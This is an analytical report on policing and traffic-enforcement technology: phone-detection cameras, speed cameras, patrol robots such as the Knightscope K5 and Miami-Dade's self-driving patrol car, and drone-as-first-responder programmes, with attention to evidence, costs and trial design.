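A laboratory can check a speed camera's measurements, but a phone-detection camera has to recognise an object in a driver's hand, through a windscreen, at motorway speed. New South Wales in Australia was an early user of phone-detection cameras. Roads Online's *Speed cameras switch to enforcement mode at regional NSW trial sites* reports that the state fines drivers for phone and seat-belt offences its cameras detect, and that the money goes to road safety programmes.

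The camera photographs the front seats from above. Image-recognition software discards the pictures that seem to show nothing wrong and passes the rest to trained people, who decide whether each picture shows an offence. The state government reported that in a 2019 pilot the cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and found more than 100,000 drivers using phones, or about one in 85.

Those totals show why the human reviewers are necessary, although they are not error rates. If the software had wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the drivers who were not on the phone, it would have sent the reviewers pictures of about 84,000 innocent drivers, nearly as many as the guilty ones. The share of flagged pictures that reviewers reject would show how often the software raises a false alarm. Counting missed detections would require searching a sample of the discarded pictures, but New South Wales deletes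 those to protect privacy, which is sensible but removes the evidence needed for the count.

Reviewers make mistakes too. In 2023, a Dutch driver was fined 380 euros for holding a phone when he was only scratching his head. The picture showed his empty hand roughly where it would be during a phone call. The software flagged the picture and a person confirmed it. A reviewer who sees only flagged pictures may come to expect a phone in each one. One way to test for this is to mix in pictures known to show no phone and count how many the reviewer confirms as violations.

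### What Spanish drones may measure

In 2019, Spain's traffic authority, the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), began fining drivers on evidence from drones. The drones film offences such as holding a phone, not wearing a seat belt or overtaking across a solid line. A crew on the ground operates each drone and its camera remotely.

The drones that DGT introduced then did not measure speed for fines, although its helicopters did. Article 83 of Spain's traffic law requires any instrument that takes measurements for a traffic charge to pass official metrological control, which is similar to type approval and calibration. The helicopters carried a speed meter that had passed this control. A video of a driver with a phone needs no such approval because it involves no measurement. Police could in principle work out a car's speed from a drone's video and the road markings, much as the British second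 check does, but that would be a measurement, so the drone would need approval. Offences that involve no measurement can still be easy to misjudge, as the phone cameras show.

### Whether cameras prevent crashes

The standard systematic review is *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, which Wilson and colleagues published in 2010 for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Of the 35 studies that met their criteria, 28 measured crashes, and all 28 found fewer crashes near the cameras after installation. The reductions ranged from 8 to 49 per cent for all crashes and from 11 to 44 per cent for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

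None of the studies in the review was a randomised trial. Most compared crashes before and after installation, usually with other roads as a control, and the reviewers rated their quality as moderate at best. The studies differed too much to combine their results into one average. The review is therefore good evidence that cameras reduce crashes, but weak evidence of the size of the reduction.

The main objection is *regression to the mean*, which means that a site chosen after an unusually bad spell will probably improve even without a camera. The same problem affects before-and-after counts at Hangzhou's junctions. Researchers can correct for it by estimating how many crashes the site would have had without the camera. In another invented example, a road had 12 crashes in the three years before its camera and seven in the three years after, a fall of 42 per cent. Similar roads average six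 crashes in three years. The best estimate of the road's underlying rate lies between its own record and that average, and if both are given equal weight, it is nine. The camera's effect is then the drop from nine to seven, or 22 per cent. In a real study, the weights depend on how much crash numbers vary between similar roads and from year to year.

The effect generally shrinks under this correction but does not disappear. Rune Elvik's 1997 study of 64 stretches of road in Norway allowed for regression to the mean and still found 20 per cent fewer injury crashes. For average speed cameras, which time a car between two points, a report commissioned by the British government cited a 36 per cent fall in fatal and serious collisions, according to Road Safety GB's *Government should review national speed limits ‘as soon as possible’* (2018). A 2016 study for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research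 charity, found the same figure after correcting for regression to the mean and the general decline in crashes.

The English fault could provide another test. National Highways cut off the data from 154 cameras because of a software problem, not because of crash numbers, so regression to the mean should matter much less. Drivers did not know for the first two months, then read about it in the news. If crashes rose only after the announcement, that would suggest cameras work mainly through what drivers believe about them. The extra traffic patrols that National Highways promised at the same time would complicate the comparison.

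## Patrol robots in New York and Miami

Drivers slow down for speed cameras because they may be fined. Patrol robots can't fine or arrest anyone, and their makers sell them largely on the idea that people behave better when they see one. New York piloted an egg-shaped robot that rolled around a subway station in late 2023, and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office unveiled a self-driving patrol car for its own pilot in October 2025. No measurement of either pilot's effect on crime seems to have been published.

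### The Knightscope K5

The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs 180 kilograms and moves at walking pace. It navigates by lidar (a laser rangefinder), sonar and satellite positioning, and films its surroundings with four cameras. Passers-by can talk to a live person using its emergency button and 16 microphones, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*.

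Once staff have mapped a site, the K5 patrols on its own inside a fixed boundary, steers around obstacles and returns to its charger. Its software can send an alert when, for example, someone is in a closed area at night. The customer's guards or police officers watch the video remotely and decide whether to send anyone. When someone presses the button, whoever answers has to work out over the intercom what is wrong and pass that information on. The robot's value in an emergency therefore depends on the people monitoring it and answering calls.

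### Two months at Times Square

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced the subway pilot in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the robot was to patrol the Times Square station for seven months, with a human partner at first. *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*, an article in a Harvard law journal's online digest, says the robot started in late September, while Sommerfeldt's *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* says early October. Its hours were midnight to six in the morning, though Popular Science found it unclear how often it made its rounds.

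Two police officers had to accompany the robot at all times. Adams suggested they were there to prevent vandalism and promised they would leave once the pilot ended, but the patrols stopped in early December. The robot then stood in a vacant storefront in the station while the city still had a contract for it. In February 2024 the mayor's office said it was considering another location, but the programme ended that year when the contract expired.

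Adams called the robot a good investment at $9 an hour. City officials had put the whole contract at about $12,250, which at that rate buys 1,361 hours, or roughly six hours a night for seven and a half months. The robot patrolled for only about two months, or some 360 hours at six hours a night, so if the city paid the full amount, each hour of patrol cost $34. The escort cost more. At an invented rate of $60 an hour per officer, two officers would add $120, bringing the total to about $154 an hour. Audacy's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station* gives a reported running cost of $60,000 to $70,000 a year, about three times the rate implied by $12,250 for seven months. The city would not tell Sommerfeldt what it had actually paid.

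The escort also made the pilot a poor test of deterrence. A thief who saw the K5 also saw two police officers beside it, so even a large fall in crime would not have shown that the robot deterred anyone. The Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to Reporting that the NYPD Subway Robot* (2024) called the machine an unnecessary expense and a gimmick. Its lawyer Shane Ferro raised a more useful objection, telling Sommerfeldt that the police never explained what the robot could do that the station's existing cameras could not. A camera on wheels can look round a corner, but Times Square already has many fixed cameras that work all day.

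### The emergency button in Huntington Park

A more serious failure had already happened in Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, where police put a K5 marked "police" in a public park in 2019. NBC News reported that October that when a fight broke out near the park, a bystander, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button several times. A recorded voice told her to step out of the way. Another woman called 911 while the robot continued on its route and played a reminder to keep the park clean. An ambulance crew later took away a woman with a head injury.

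The button placed a call to Knightscope, but only the bystander's telephone call brought help. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC that calls from the robot did not yet go to his department because the programme was still in a trial phase. A company's staff can at best telephone the local emergency operators and repeat what they have heard, which adds a step even when somebody answers promptly.

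This was a missed detection, although no sensor failed. Guebara noticed the emergency herself and reasonably went to the police robot instead of phoning, because it was close and had an emergency button. A robot without a button would have served her better, because she would have called 911 at once. The police could have found the fault before deploying the robot by pressing the button and checking who answered. They could also have covered the button until it was connected.

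### Accidents and cancelled contracts

Other documented accidents with the K5 are few and mostly minor. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, written with the non-profit newsroom Proof News, reports that in 2016 one rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. Knightscope said that the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. In 2017 another fell into a fountain in Washington. During a one-month test at San Antonio's airport in 2024, the robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around, and did not respond efficiently to door alarms. The airport decided against a one-year lease at $21,000.

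Customers have often given up on such robots. Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots from all manufacturers since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The latest public patrol to end was in Dublin, Ohio, where a K5 called DubBot watched a downtown park. The city stopped its two-year pilot in May 2026 after less than ten months, having recorded no criminal incidents, tickets or arrests from it. Prada (2026), in *Ohio Gives Up On Robot Cop After 10 Months*, joked about the lack of arrests. That is partly fair, but there would also be no arrests if the robot had deterred all crime or if the park had none to deter. Dublin's better reason for stopping was that the robot did not fully meet the city's operational needs.

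Now that the New York and Dublin deployments have ended, the K5 has little visible role in American policing. Knightscope bought a company of human security guards in 2026, and its chief executive, William Santana Li, now promotes combining people and machines.

### Miami-Dade's self-driving patrol car

The Police Unmanned Ground vehicle, or PUG, looks much more capable of stopping a driver. It is a 2022 Ford Explorer with the sheriff's markings, according to the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office staff newsletter *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together*. Policing Lab, a Miami non-profit that former police officers and analysts help run, developed the car and donated its use to the office. Additional cars would cost $150,000 to $200,000 each, a Policing Lab representative said in the Miami Herald's *Meet Miami-Dade's new 'Robocop'*.

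Perrone Robotics, a Virginia company, supplies the driving system, a kit that converts ordinary vehicles. It combines lidar, radar, cameras and satellite positioning. The sheriff's office rates the car at Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in set conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no such person within its set conditions. Yet Anthony Grubisic of Policing Lab, quoted in WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service*, said full control of steering and braking would come in a later phase, as would a deputy who could take over remotely. If that is right, the car still had a human driver when the pilot began.

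The sensors include 360-degree cameras, thermal imaging and plate readers, all of which feed the sheriff's real-time crime centre. A plate reader photographs a number plate, converts it to text and compares it with databases such as stolen-car lists. The PUG cannot pull anyone over, so a match only gives deputies elsewhere a place to look, and they need to check the match first. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on a woman and four children after a reader matched their car's plate number with that of a stolen motorcycle from another state.

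The drone on the roof is a Fotokite, which flies on a cable. The cable supplies power, so the drone can stay up for hours, but it also prevents the drone from following a suspect away from the car. The drone could scan for a missing person, as the newsletter suggests, but only in the area around the car.

CBS News' *Miami-Dade authorities debut driverless police car to patrol neighborhoods* also mentions support at crash scenes. Even with no one inside, a marked car with flashing lights could park behind a wreck and warn approaching traffic. But the PUG has a limited speed and is not allowed on highways, so it could not reach the crashes where drivers most need the warning.

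### The pilot year

Policing Lab announced a 12-month pilot on 1 October 2025 and promised to evaluate response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust. It also said that the car would be assigned to the Community Affairs Bureau for the pilot and appear at public events. Displaying the car at events cannot shorten response times, and nobody could measure its effect on burglary.

Sean Malinowski, Policing Lab's managing partner, described the three stages in Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026). For the first six months, residents could see the car at events. It would then be tested for six months to a year on a closed site, such as a park, with a safety driver aboard. In the third stage, it would patrol the streets without a driver. If the stages began at the launch, the first driverless patrol would come between October 2026 and April 2027, after the pilot's planned end. Sheriff Rosie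 Cordero-Stutz had a faster schedule in mind, with patrols starting before the end of 2025 and a deputy in the front seat for at least the first year.

The slower timetable proved more accurate. In January 2026 the sheriff's spokeswoman told WLRN that the car was not yet active in the field, deputies were still in training and the pilot had no end date. The year planned for the pilot ended on 30 September 2026. Two months later, neither the sheriff's office nor Policing Lab appears to have published an evaluation or announced that regular patrols had started.

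Favourable accounts of the car appeared before any results were available. In her essay *When the patrol car drives itself*, Cardona, a Californian police captain, writes that the PUG "has demonstrated the potential benefits" of such a vehicle. Her source for that sentence is the launch announcement, published the day the car debuted. A police chief reading the essay could easily think the benefits had already been shown, when they had only been promised.

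### 8,000 hours at a third of the cost

Malinowski argues that the car could patrol for about 8,000 hours a year at about a third of the cost of putting an officer in a vehicle. The car can run for 22 hours a day, or 8,030 hours a year. That schedule leaves 730 hours for maintenance, not the 1,000 Malinowski mentions, and no time for breakdowns, storms or crash repairs.

Wear is a bigger problem. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a car would cover 96,000 miles in 8,000 hours, and American police forces commonly replace patrol cars at around 100,000. The car would need replacing after little more than a year unless it spent much of its time parked. Parking it may be a good way to use it, but the self-driving system, presumably the most expensive part, would then get less use.

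"A third of the cost" could refer to the yearly or the hourly cost. In invented round figures, an officer with a car might cost $120,000 a year and work 2,000 hours, which is $60 an hour. A third of the yearly cost is $40,000. The purchase price alone, spread over five years, comes to $30,000 to $40,000 a year, so almost nothing would remain for fuel, insurance and the service contract on the driving system. The hourly reading is more plausible, because a third of the hourly cost is $20, which gives a budget of $160,000 a year for 8,000 hours of operation.

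Even that budget depends on how many people supervise the car. With a safety driver aboard, 8,000 hours of patrol require four deputies' working time, which costs $480,000, and the PUG costs more than an ordinary patrol car. Remote supervision costs the same if each deputy watches only one car. After $40,000 for the vehicle, the budget has $120,000 left, enough for a quarter of that supervision. Each deputy would have to watch at least four cars at once, and more than four to leave money for repairs, fuel and software. Malinowski said that Policing Lab was still working out the price.

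He also compared the car's patrol time with the 300 hours a year he thinks an officer realistically spends on patrol, which makes one PUG equal to nearly 27 officers. This comparison is unfair to the officers, who spend much of the other 1,700 hours answering calls, taking statements and arresting people, none of which the car can do.

### What research on human patrols implies

Malinowski believes the car can deter 20 to 30 per cent of crime in the areas it patrols, and says studies support the general idea. Research on police patrols supports part of that idea, but all of the main experiments used human officers.

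Adding police cars to an area may not reduce crime. In Kansas City in the early 1970s, George Kelling and colleagues compared districts with no routine patrol, the usual amount, and two or three times as much. Crime and fear of crime hardly differed. Later experiments concentrated officers on *hot spots*, the few corners and blocks where much of a city's crime happens, and crime fell in most of them. Anthony Braga and David Weisburd estimated the average reduction at about 16 per cent. Malinowski's range is therefore optimistic but not absurd, if the car patrols hot spots. Those experiments often included searches, arrests or work on the causes of crime, so the average does not measure the effect of police visibility alone.

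Two experiments tested patrols more like the PUG's. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) sent police cars to small areas where software predicted crime. Property crime was 31 per cent lower than expected where marked cars patrolled, while unmarked cars brought no clear benefit. This fits the theory that visible patrols deter crime, although the areas had so few crimes that the drop could have been chance. In the English city of Peterborough, Barak Ariel and colleagues (2016) tested patrols by community support officers, who carry no weapons and have few powers, and found 39 per cent less crime at the hot spots the officers visited. Patrols can therefore deter crime without guns, but support officers can also talk to people, recognise a face from last week and call a colleague to the scene.

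Christopher Koper found in Minneapolis in 1995 that the benefit of a police visit grew with its length up to about 15 minutes and then declined. The car should therefore make many short stops, because eight thousand hours in one place would mostly be wasted. Ariel and colleagues later tested 15-minute patrols on London Underground platforms and found that most of the reduction in calls to the police came while the officers were away. Offenders apparently allowed for the chance that officers would return.

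That finding can support either side of the argument about an empty car. If people respond to any sign of police attention, the PUG's frequent visits could affect their behavior for hours after it leaves. But if they respond to the risk of arrest, the effect will last only until they learn that nobody gets out. At night a passer-by may be unable to tell whether a moving car is empty, which would help at first. There is a small warning from a campus in Tempe, Arizona, where Adam Pioth filmed himself outwitting a security robot that had ordered him to leave. The video became popular entertainment, and he often went back to visit the robots.

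### A trial that would settle it

The basic question is whether an empty police car reduces crime, and police could test that without a self-driving car. A deputy could park an ordinary marked car at a hot spot, lock it and leave in a colleague's vehicle. If parked cars had no effect over several months, police would need a good reason to expect a moving one to do better.

A fuller trial might start with 40 hot spots of similar size. The PUG would visit 20 of them, chosen at random, and the other 20 would get only normal policing. Twenty stops of 15 minutes take five hours, so the car could make three rounds a day and still have seven of its 22 hours for driving. In randomly chosen weeks, a deputy would sit visibly in the front seat. Comparing those weeks with the others would show the deputy's effect, which couldn't be measured in New York because the robot always had an escort.

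The trial would have to last long enough to distinguish the car's effect from chance. If each hot spot normally has two property crimes a month and the car prevents 20 per cent of them, then after three months the places without the car would have had about 120 crimes and the places with it 96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. After a year the totals would be 480 and 384, and chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand trials. Crimes come in clusters, so the trial would need more time or more places than this calculation suggests.

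Researchers should also count crimes in the surrounding streets, in case offenders move there, and compare the first months with the last to see whether the effect fades. They should use crimes that residents report, because the car's own cameras would record extra offences wherever it went. They could then compare the cost per crime prevented with that of an officer who makes the same stops.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether patrol robots caused an improvement. Three small robots from another company, Daxbot, patrolled a downtown car park in Salem, Oregon, for three months in 2026. Complaints about the car park fell sharply after the robots left. A police sergeant told Proof News that the drop might be due to lasting effects of the patrols or to new traffic-calming devices.

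### Raleigh's proposal

Rico Boyce, the police chief of Raleigh, North Carolina, has proposed autonomous patrol vehicles that would follow preset routes downtown and stream live video to the department's crime centre, according to Faith Wardwell and Nolan Wilkinson in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026). The plan closely resembles Miami's. Their report appeared two days after the PUG's planned year ended.

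The usual argument for such cars is that police forces lack officers. Malinowski speaks of departments that are 25 to 30 per cent short. This argument is weaker in Raleigh, where Boyce said in April that staffing was adequate again after years of shortages, according to Axios' *Raleigh Police Chief reflects on city's growing pains, new technology* (2026). The latest academy class had 62 recruits. Boyce also said that the force must keep growing with the city, so a cheap extra patrol might still appeal. Preset downtown routes would at least suit an experiment, since the city could draw up twice as many routes as it needs and randomly choose which ones the cars drive.

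## Drones sent to emergency calls

In a *drone as first responder* (DFR) programme, police send a drone only after somebody has called for help, to reach the address quickly and show them what is there. The patrol robots in New York and Miami, by contrast, were meant to prevent crime by being seen. Speed is fairly easy to measure, so the evidence for these drones is better than for patrol robots. In a trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, just outside Washington, drones typically arrived 4.6 minutes after the emergency call and patrol officers after 12.3 minutes, but what the police gain from the drones' earlier arrival is much less certain.

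### From the call to the decision

Montgomery's drone staff use software called Live911 to listen to 911 calls live, so they can launch a drone before a dispatcher finishes processing the call. Montgomery County Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program* says the drones respond only to 911 calls and officers' requests for support. They do not fly to a crime that has ended if the suspect has left and nobody is in danger.

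Whoever decides whether to launch a drone must also check that it can reach the scene. *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre linked to the US Justice Department, lists the weather, the distance and the type of call as factors to consider. If a more urgent call comes in, the pilot can redirect a drone already in the air.

While the drone flies to a call, its camera points at the horizon to protect privacy. Over the scene, the camera tilts down and starts recording, and the pilot describes the scene to the officers driving there. The pilot can also phone the caller to ask, for example, which of two men has the knife. The pilot then advises the officers to continue or to approach differently, or decides that nobody needs to come.

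WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) gives an example of the second outcome. A caller reported a man outside a 7-Eleven gesturing as if he had a handgun. The pilot zoomed in and saw the man scrolling through a phone and then pointing it at people. Officers still went, but mainly to check on his welfare. The third outcome occurred in Germantown in June 2026, when people were throwing rocks at a train. The drone shone its spotlight on them and they left. No officer attended, and nobody was identified or questioned.

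### What the drone does by itself

The newest drones fly largely on their own. David Cameron, who created the drone programme in Campbell, California, explained in the Federal Aviation Administration article *Drone Debrief* that a rooftop box opens and the drone takes off and follows a pre-programmed route to the call. It steers around obstacles. A licensed pilot watches each flight from a control room and can take over at any time.

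People make nearly all the other decisions, including which call to send the drone to and whether officers are still needed, so the drone is semi-autonomous by NIST's definition.

Miami Beach is testing drones that fly to traffic stops without a pilot steering them. When an officer at a stop requests backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position so that a drone can launch and fly there. According to CJTTEC, most flights in Miami Beach are still manual because the streets are narrow and the pilots work closely with officers.

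### From rooftops to docks

Chula Vista, a city near San Diego, started the first such programme in October 2018. Staff launched drones by hand from rooftops, and a *teleoperator*, a trained pilot in the police operations centre, flew them to calls. The city belonged to one of ten teams that the FAA had chosen to test new uses of drones. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site that strongly supports these programmes, this helped the city get unusually broad permission to fly *beyond visual line of sight*, where neither the pilot nor an observer can see the aircraft directly.

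Chula Vista Police Department (2020) classed 37 per cent of the first 2,500 or so calls as people causing a disturbance and 16 per cent as psychological evaluations, so most of the early work did not involve serious crime.

Montgomery's police visited Chula Vista and two other Californian forces in 2023 and launched their own programme that November. They needed a contractor on each roof used for launches. According to White's *DFR in action*, the contractor oversaw the launch and handed the drone to a police pilot once it reached the scene. The contractor also changed batteries, uploaded video and watched the drone throughout the flight. Keeping a drone in sight usually limits it to about a mile and a half from its base.

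In July 2026 the county replaced this system with 12 Skydio drones at six sites. Each site has two docks, weatherproof boxes that launch and recharge the drones, so one drone can leave for a new call while the other is still out. The docks have receivers that detect nearby aircraft, and nobody has to stand on the roof. The police told The Banner that coverage would grow from about 30 square miles to 85, out of the county's 500.

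The pilots now work from one operations centre in Gaithersburg. By November, police were flying 700 missions a month, according to WCBM's *Montgomery County police deploy 911-dispatched drones to reach emergencies faster* (2026).

### Permission to fly out of sight

American flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. A drone's pilot is not aboard and cannot do this, so a police force needs a waiver from the FAA to fly beyond visual line of sight. Getting one often took months until April 2025, when the FAA introduced a standard application for public safety agencies. CJTTEC reports that the FAA now approves most of these applications within a week. The agency issued more than 950 drone waivers in the first eight months. Montgomery could have installed its docks earlier, but the waivers removed much of the reason for having people on roofs.

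The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes two versions of the waiver. About 87 per cent of applicants use *shielded operations*, which means flying low enough for buildings and trees to keep other aircraft away. The drone must stay within 200 feet of the ground, but away from controlled airspace it may fly up to 100 feet above an obstacle that is within 100 feet of it, and never above 400 feet. Next to a 150-foot office block, for example, it could fly at 250 feet.

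A shielded drone also needs a flashing light and a receiver for ADS-B, the radio signal many aircraft use to broadcast their position. To detect aircraft that do not broadcast, police need radar, microphones or cameras. This equipment qualifies them for the second version of the waiver, which allows flights up to 400 feet, but only about 13 per cent of applicants have it.

Observers are optional under both versions of the waiver, but each pilot may fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA approves an exception case by case. Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (September 2026) describes the same two versions.

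A general rule, Part 108, is meant to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine for all kinds of operators. The FAA published a draft in August 2025 and has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under government review on 3 December. Until it takes effect, police rely on the waivers to fly drones out of sight. The waivers last 48 months, so existing programmes can probably continue for some time whatever the new rule says.

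The draft would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some places. This is hard in practice because a small drone is very difficult to see from a cockpit. The FAA reopened the consultation on this point in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

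### The Montgomery County trial

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who was a police officer in Salt Lake City for 20 years, ran a trial with the Montgomery police from December 2025 to April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls it the world's first randomised controlled trial of drones as first responders. It covered 652 drone deployments.

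Drones reached the scene a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74 per cent of the time. Almost half of the drones arrived before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. In 19.5 per cent of deployments, or about 127 calls, the pilot decided that nobody needed to attend in person.

The university's article does not specify what was randomised, and no paper with the full method seems to have been published. The comparison of arrival times does not depend much on this, since it measures how soon two kinds of responder reached the scene. But Mourtgos also reports that response times improved on calls where no drone flew, apparently because drones had freed officers to attend them, and that claim depends entirely on the study's design.

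Assigning drones to individual calls at random would have understated their effect, because officers freed by the drones would have reached the calls without drones sooner too. Choosing whole days at random on which drones could fly would have made the days without drones a fair comparison for all calls. New recruits or a quiet winter could distort a comparison with an earlier period.

The gap of nearly eight minutes also reflects two advantages: a drone avoids traffic, and its pilot hears the call live through Live911. A patrol officer may have to wait for a dispatcher and finish an earlier job first. Patrol officers can use Live911 too, so a police force that gave it to them might get some of the improvement without buying a drone, though it would not shorten the wait for a free officer.

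The trial tested the old system of rooftop contractors, which the county began replacing about two months after the trial ended. The trial also began around the time that a crane for a new railway line blocked the flight paths in downtown Silver Spring. The police moved that site's drone to White Oak from October 2025 until 5 February 2026, according to The MoCo Show's *Police Resume Drone Program in Downtown Silver Spring* (2026). The docks may well do better than the system in the trial, because they cover more ground and each site has a spare drone.

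### One minute or 4.6

White reports an average response time of 53 seconds for Montgomery's drones, and WTOP, using the police's public dashboard, reports just over a minute. The trial's figure is about five times as long. It is measured from the emergency call, while the dashboard's is almost certainly measured from the drone's takeoff, which would make the figures compatible.

The drone's speed supports this explanation. The county says its older drones fly at up to about 35 mph. At that speed, a drone covers about half a mile in 53 seconds, and half a mile is a typical distance for a flight that stays visible from a roof. If the 53 seconds started at the call, they would also have to include the caller's description of the emergency, the pilot's decision and the take-off.

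For example, suppose a resident calls at 22:00:00 to report a burglar. The pilot listens, finds the address and checks the wind and the airspace. The drone takes off at 22:03:40 and reaches the house at 22:04:35. The dashboard would record the 55-second flight, while the trial would record the full wait of about 4.6 minutes. The trial's figure should therefore be used for comparison with a patrol car's 12.3 minutes.

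Other forces' response times may also leave out part of the time since the emergency call. CJTTEC reports an average of 70 seconds in Brookhaven, Georgia, and its description of the procedure suggests that this is also measured from launch. Skydio, which makes Montgomery's new drones, advertises 88 seconds in Redmond, Washington, as the time to get a drone "deployed and overhead", which could include the launch but probably not the telephone call.

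Chula Vista's published average response time of 96.98 seconds covers only the calls where a drone arrived first. By 8 May 2026, its drones had flown to more than 25,000 calls and arrived first at 17,170 of them. The average leaves out many of the slowest flights, because a drone that takes longer is more likely to find an officer already there. If seven flights in ten averaged 97 seconds and the other three averaged 240 (an invented figure), the overall average would be 140 seconds.

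The shares in the table are easier to compare than the times, though each police force decides for itself what counts as a call that needed no officer.

| Programme | Source | Drone calls | Drone arrived first | No officer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, to 2020 | Chula Vista Police Department | about 2,500 | not given | 24% |
| Chula Vista, to May 2026 | DroneXL | 25,000 | 69% | 19% |
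| Montgomery, first six months | WTOP | 541 | 71% | 12% |
| Montgomery, trial | University of South Carolina | 652 | 74% of joint responses | 19.5% |

Chula Vista says its drones assisted in 4,138 arrests, about one for every six calls, though officers would have made some of those arrests without a drone.

### Calls closed from the air

Police use *clearance* to mean either finishing with a call or solving a crime, usually by charging someone. The trial's 19.5 per cent refers to calls. A drone can clear a call in two minutes by finding nobody there, even if a burglar has just left and the burglary remains unsolved. The trial's published results do not cover solved crimes.

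A pilot who correctly decides that no officer is needed saves the police a journey, but a wrong decision is a missed detection, possibly a serious one. A camera above a house cannot show a woman whose partner is holding her inside, and a man lying still on a bench may be asleep or dying. Chula Vista has closed 4,629 calls without sending a patrol. If 1 per cent of those decisions were wrong, about 46 people who needed an officer did not get one. The actual figure could be lower or higher, and the published totals do not include it.

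Police could check what drone cameras miss by sending an officer to a random tenth of the calls that pilots want to close. A cheaper method would be to count how often somebody calls again about the same address within a day. Neither is difficult, and a force that is proud of its closed calls should do at least one of them.

San Francisco's police designed a study in 2026 of sending drones to low-priority calls. Coles (2026) registered the plan in advance in *Trial Phoenix*, which makes it harder to choose the most flattering result afterwards. For each eligible call in one district, the pilot flips a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The study compares three groups of calls: those with a drone, those without one in the same district, and similar calls in a second district that has no drones. The second district helps because officers freed by drones might speed up every call in the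 first, including those without a drone.

The main outcomes are how long a call takes to clear, how long someone takes to arrive, and how the call ends. The study was expected to include about 2,500 calls a month from 18 May to 31 August, far more than in Montgomery. The registry entry dates from before the study began and contains no results.

The coin flip is the weakest part of the design because a pilot who badly wants to help with a particular call can flip again without anyone knowing. A computer that assigned each call and stored the result would prevent this. The plan also includes no count of calls that pilots closed wrongly, so if drones clear calls faster, the study will not show whether some of them should have stayed open.

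### Force and cost

Police often argue that drones reduce the use of force, because officers who know what they are approaching are less likely to be frightened into shooting. White describes a report of an armed person at a Montgomery playground, where the drone's camera showed a man lighting a cigarette with a gun-shaped lighter. The argument is plausible, since officers who had only the caller's description might have arrived with their guns drawn. But a drone pilot could also mistake a phone for a gun, and officers might trust the pilot more than they would a frightened caller.

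Anecdotes cannot show which happens more often, and the Montgomery trial was far too small to do so. If officers used force in one of every 200 such calls (an invented rate), 652 calls would produce about three incidents. If drones halved that number, the difference of one or two incidents could easily be due to chance. Mourtgos has carried out a second study with a large urban police department to help answer the questions about force, workload and cost. He expected to publish it in the summer of 2026.

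The saving in officers' time looks modest compared with the staff time a programme needs. At 700 missions a month, Montgomery's drones would close about 1,640 calls a year without an officer, if they still close 19.5 per cent of calls this way, as in the trial. If each closed call saves an officer one hour, the total is less than one officer's working year. The county has hired three full-time drone pilots, who together work about 6,000 hours a year. Each closed call would have to save more than three and a half officer-hours to offset the pilots' time, excluding the cost of the drones.

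Docks remove the need for contractors on the roof, but the drones still need pilots. Saggiomo's *Drone as First Responder* lists two sergeants, six officers and ten civilians for Las Vegas, which opened a drone operations centre in January 2026. A programme of this size therefore has to be justified mainly by what officers learn before they arrive, and the value of that is much harder to measure in hours. Robert Landau of the Silver Spring Justice Coalition, a local campaign group, told The Banner that Montgomery's programme was unproven and called for an independent study. "Unproven" is a fair description of the evidence so far on crime, use of force and cost.

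### At a traffic collision

The best-known drone-assisted traffic rescue took place in October 2023, when a man was trapped in a burning car beside a freeway in Chula Vista. According to DroneXL, the drone located the car and guided officers to it, and they pulled the man out seconds before flames engulfed it. Emergencies on fast roads are hard to locate because a caller who has just driven past may not know the last exit or even the direction of travel.

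A more typical flight took place in November 2026, when a television crew watched a Montgomery pilot send a drone to a crash on Quince Orchard Road. An officer was already there, so the drone returned without helping, but it was soon free for another call.

A drone sent to a crash can show how many vehicles are involved, which lanes are blocked, whether anything is burning and which way an ambulance can get through. At night, its thermal camera may find someone who was thrown from a car into a dark field. Fairfax County Police Department's *FCPD Launches Drone as First Responder Program to Enhance Emergency Response* (2026) includes crash scenes and traffic incidents among the planned uses. Montgomery's drones also help afterwards by assisting the unit that reconstructs collisions.

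No police force seems to have published measurements of how drones affect the response to collisions, such as the time until an ambulance arrives or a lane reopens. Crashes are a small part of the drones' work. Montgomery's police told The Banner that they use drones most often for thefts, assaults, trespassing, burglaries and rescues with the fire service. The trial's results therefore cannot simply be applied to crashes. This is especially true of the share of calls that needed no officer, because a pilot watching two drivers exchange details beside their dented cars cannot see whether either has internal bleeding.

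The Montgomery programme's drones also cover only 85 square miles, or 17 per cent of the county. Captain Tony Galladora, who runs the programme, said the police put their drone stations at the hot spots for emergency calls. Those are mostly town centres. An unlit motorway at two in the morning, where a drone could help most, is likely to be outside the covered area.

### Fog, lost links and collisions

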